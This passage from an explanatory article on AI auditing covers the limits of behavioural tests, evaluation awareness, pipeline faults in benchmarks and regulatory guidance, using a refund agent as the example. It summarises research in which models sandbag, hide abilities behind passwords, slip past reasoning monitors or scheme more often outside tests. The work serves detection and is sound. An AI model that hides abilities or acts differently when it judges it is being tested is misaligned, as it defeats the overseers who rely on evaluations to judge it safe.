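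These results assume that the model's reply depends only on what it perceives in the current input, with no memory of earlier tests. They also assume that the evaluator tries both inputs in a pair that the model confuses, which nobody can guarantee when there are too many pairs to test. Mahran treats any randomness in the replies as part of the input. If the evaluator cannot control that randomness, a model that confuses two inputs still has at most a 25% chance of getting both right by luck, and at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so five times in a row.

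The proof also shows only that a perfect imitation exists. To produce it, the model would still need information about how the weaker model behaves and the ability to compute each of the weaker model's replies.

### How an auditor might break the tie

Both theorems describe worst cases, in which the match is perfect, and neither gives the probability that one occurs. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that good behaviour in tests implies deception, and says that behavioural tests remain indispensable for measuring capability and finding clear failures. Actual attempts at hiding are often clumsy. Mahran reviews experiments by Li, Phuong and Siegel (2025), who told models to underperform while another model monitored their written reasoning. Among the attempts that lowered the score, the monitor caught most even when the models knew about it, approving 16% to 36%, compared with 2% to 6% when they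 did not know.

One way to separate behaviours that look the same in tests is to make the tests harder to recognise. Santos-Grueiro proves that the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use is limited by how much information the model receives about which of the two it is in. A simpler version of this limit uses the accuracy of the model's best possible guess. Suppose half of its inputs are tests and that guess, based on everything the model sees, is right 55% of the time. The rate of any action can then differ between tests and use by at most 10 percentage points (2 × 55% − 100%). At 90% accuracy, the limit would be 80 points. More realistic tests therefore reduce the possible difference, but even 10 points is a lot for a dangerous action.

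Nobody can easily measure how well a model could guess which inputs are tests. An auditor can ask people to separate unlabelled test inputs from real ones, and rewrite the tests if they succeed. But as Vishwarupe and colleagues warn, a model may notice features that people miss.

Another way is to alter the model. Tice and colleagues (2025) told models to underperform, then added random noise to their weights, which raised their scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless a prompt contained a password, and often recovered the ability by training them further on a few good examples. Mahran's theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only to a fixed model. These researchers had induced the hiding themselves, so their success is weaker evidence that the methods would work on a model that hides an ability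 for other reasons.

Reading a model's internal activity can help too. A tool that finds a difference between two internal states proves that the model distinguishes them, but a tool that finds none may be too coarse to detect it. Santos-Grueiro recommends access to internals without claiming that current methods can guarantee anything.

An outside auditor usually needs the developer's help for all of this, because the developer holds the weights and the records of real use. The AuditBench experiments also showed that an auditor's success depends heavily on which tools their access allows them to use. But no developer can guarantee that the model itself will cooperate. Mahran concludes that if a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to use) relies on behaviour alone to show that a model lacks an ability, it has to assume that the model is cooperating.

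### Matching the claim to the evidence

An evaluator who cannot rule out a difference between tests and use can still make claims that survive one. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this difference the Evaluation Differential:

ED = rate in tests − rate in use.

No average over both settings can reveal it, just as a mean score does not reveal which test cases an agent fails.

The effect on a claim depends on the type of claim:

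| Type of claim | Example for the refund agent | If behaviour differs between tests and use |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | It can decline an unverified customer | Still true, for the conditions tested |
| Bound | It pays wrongly no more often in use than in tests | Holds if there is evidence that the tests make wrongful payment at least as likely |
| Prevalence | It pays wrongly on 1% of requests | Weaker: the 1% applies only to the tests |
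| Threshold | It pays wrongly on fewer than 2% of real requests | May be false even though the test result meets the limit |

The paper calls the first two "stable", the third "degraded" and the fourth "inverted" when the difference is large enough to reverse the claim. If nobody can estimate the difference, the claim is "undetermined".

In its worked example of a threshold claim, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims that the rate in use is at most 10%. If other evidence suggests that the tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points (ED = −20), the estimated rate in use is 5 − (−20) = 25%, and the claim fails. Even without an estimate of ED, an evaluator can report the five-point margin, meaning that the claim is true only if scheming is at most five percentage points more common in use than in the tests.

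To estimate the difference, an evaluator runs the same tasks in two forms, one like a typical test and one like ordinary use, and scores both by the same rule. For the refund agent, the evaluator could send the same request twice, first with an obviously invented customer record and then with one in the format of the shop's real records. If the results differ, the evaluator removes possible cues one at a time to find which ones matter. Real use varies, so it makes sense to try several versions of the ordinary form.

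If only the developer decides what counts as ordinary use, the audit may miss whatever the developer overlooked, so Vishwarupe and colleagues want independent auditors and affected institutions to be able to challenge that decision. They have so far applied their method only to published incidents, without making new measurements, so its value in a live audit is untested.

### Checking that the audit itself worked

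A finding can also be wrong because of a mistake in the audit's own software. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, recorded the mistakes they made while checking five safety benchmarks on two small open models. They edited the benchmark questions and measured whether the models' scores changed only when they should. They describe five kinds of failure:

- **The edit never arrives.** One type of edit changed none of the prompts that the scorer used for two of the benchmarks. A check on a different file had suggested that nearly all the edits worked.
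- **The grader can't read the answer.** A text-matching rule understood only 44% of one model's answers to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and marked the rest wrong.
- **The scorer measures the wrong thing.** A score of 99% on a test of stereotypes looked like excellent fairness. The scorer had counted the stereotypical sentence as the correct answer, so the score meant the opposite.
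- **The error margin is wrong.** The software resampled the original and edited questions separately, although each edited question belonged with its original.
- **The number has two meanings.** A model's answers did not change when the people in a question changed. This could mean that the model was fair or that the test was not working.

The researchers introduced one scoring fault while fixing another problem. The repaired scorer checked only the model's 50 most likely next tokens, which usually included neither possible answer. When both were missing, it used the same default every time, so the edits to wording appeared to have exactly zero effect.

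The refund audit could go wrong in similar ways. A mutant might survive because the test software never loaded its edited prompt. An evaluator should therefore save the exact prompt that each mutant received.

Li and colleagues propose six checks that a result must pass before it counts as confirmed. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark was confirmed, and none could have been, because they had not yet fully implemented two of the checks. They also suggest publishing a record of every fault found, giving its identifier and type, when and how it was found, which results it affected, how it looked in the reported numbers, whether a repair had introduced it, the fix and a test for it, the results before and after, and whether any of the problem remains. Their evidence, a single case study of their own software, shows that such faults can produce plausible numbers, but not how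 often they do.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a larger audit of this kind, which checked eight cybersecurity benchmarks for 15 possible failures. The auditors recorded the presence of each failure separately from its effect on the scores, because they could not always measure the effect. An audit report can likewise list a fault even if its effect is unknown.

### What the rules ask for

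Current rules leave most of the wording to the auditor. Li and colleagues compare the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, with voluntary guidance from the US standards institute NIST and a Chinese national standard. All three call for documented evidence from evaluations, but none requires a particular academic benchmark.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that results from test conditions also hold in real ones, so evaluation awareness is directly relevant to it.

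The Network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, wrote its document for third-party evaluators. It advises them to state what they measured and what they left out, to keep full logs of the model and any model that graded it, and to record the model version, provider and settings. If a model says it may be in a test, evaluators should report this and discuss how it affects the results. They should not conclude that the models were unaware just because none of them said so.

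The guidance covers automated tests of what models can do, but not tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Much of its advice would still suit an audit of the refund agent, though it doesn't cover how to interpret the results.

The auditor's access also limits what the report can claim. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, API access is enough to compare behaviour in test-like and ordinary settings and to find which cues matter. Checking whether the model states that it recognises a test requires its replies and, ideally, its written reasoning. Detecting unstated recognition usually requires access to the model's internals, which few outsiders have. A report should therefore say which of these the auditor could examine.

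### A finding for the refund agent

Suppose the auditor has improved the refund suite by moving three of its cases to the 30-day boundary and recording the agent's reasons. With invented figures, the finding might read:

> We ran four test cases 60 times each. The agent paid every verified customer whose order was 30 days old. It declined verified customers on day 31 and unverified customers on days 30 and 45, and always gave the true reason. Its error rate on any one of these cases could still be as high as 5% (95% confidence). An agent that regularly ignored identity, ignored the date, paid until day 40, declined everything or gave false reasons would have failed. The suite cannot tell an agent that ignores the date from one that pays until day 40, because both pay on day 31. We also made 12 faulty versions of the agent and confirmed on separate inputs that 11 of them behaved differently.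 The suite caught nine. It missed one that pays twice if the customer repeats the request, and one that stops checking identity after the sixth message. We did not test repeated requests, conversations of more than six messages, or languages other than English. We assumed that the agent applies a single cut-off to the age of an order, that the provider did not change the model during the tests, and that the agent treats test customers like real ones. To check the last assumption, we sent 60 more requests from unverified customers in the format of the shop's real records. The agent declined them all and never mentioned a test. We could not examine its internal activity, so it may have recognised these requests as tests too.

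The figure "100% passed" would be accurate, but the shop couldn't use it to decide what to do next. With this version, the shop can see that it should test repeated requests and longer conversations before launch.

The finding describes what the agent did in the tests and doesn't set a limit on how often it would wrongly pay real customers. If the shop wants assurance that the agent wrongly pays fewer than 1% of unverified customers, 60 runs of each case are too few, whether or not the agent recognises tests. To support that claim for one test case, the auditor would need about 300 runs without a wrongful payment. To extend it to real customers, the auditor would also need evidence about how the tests differ from real use.
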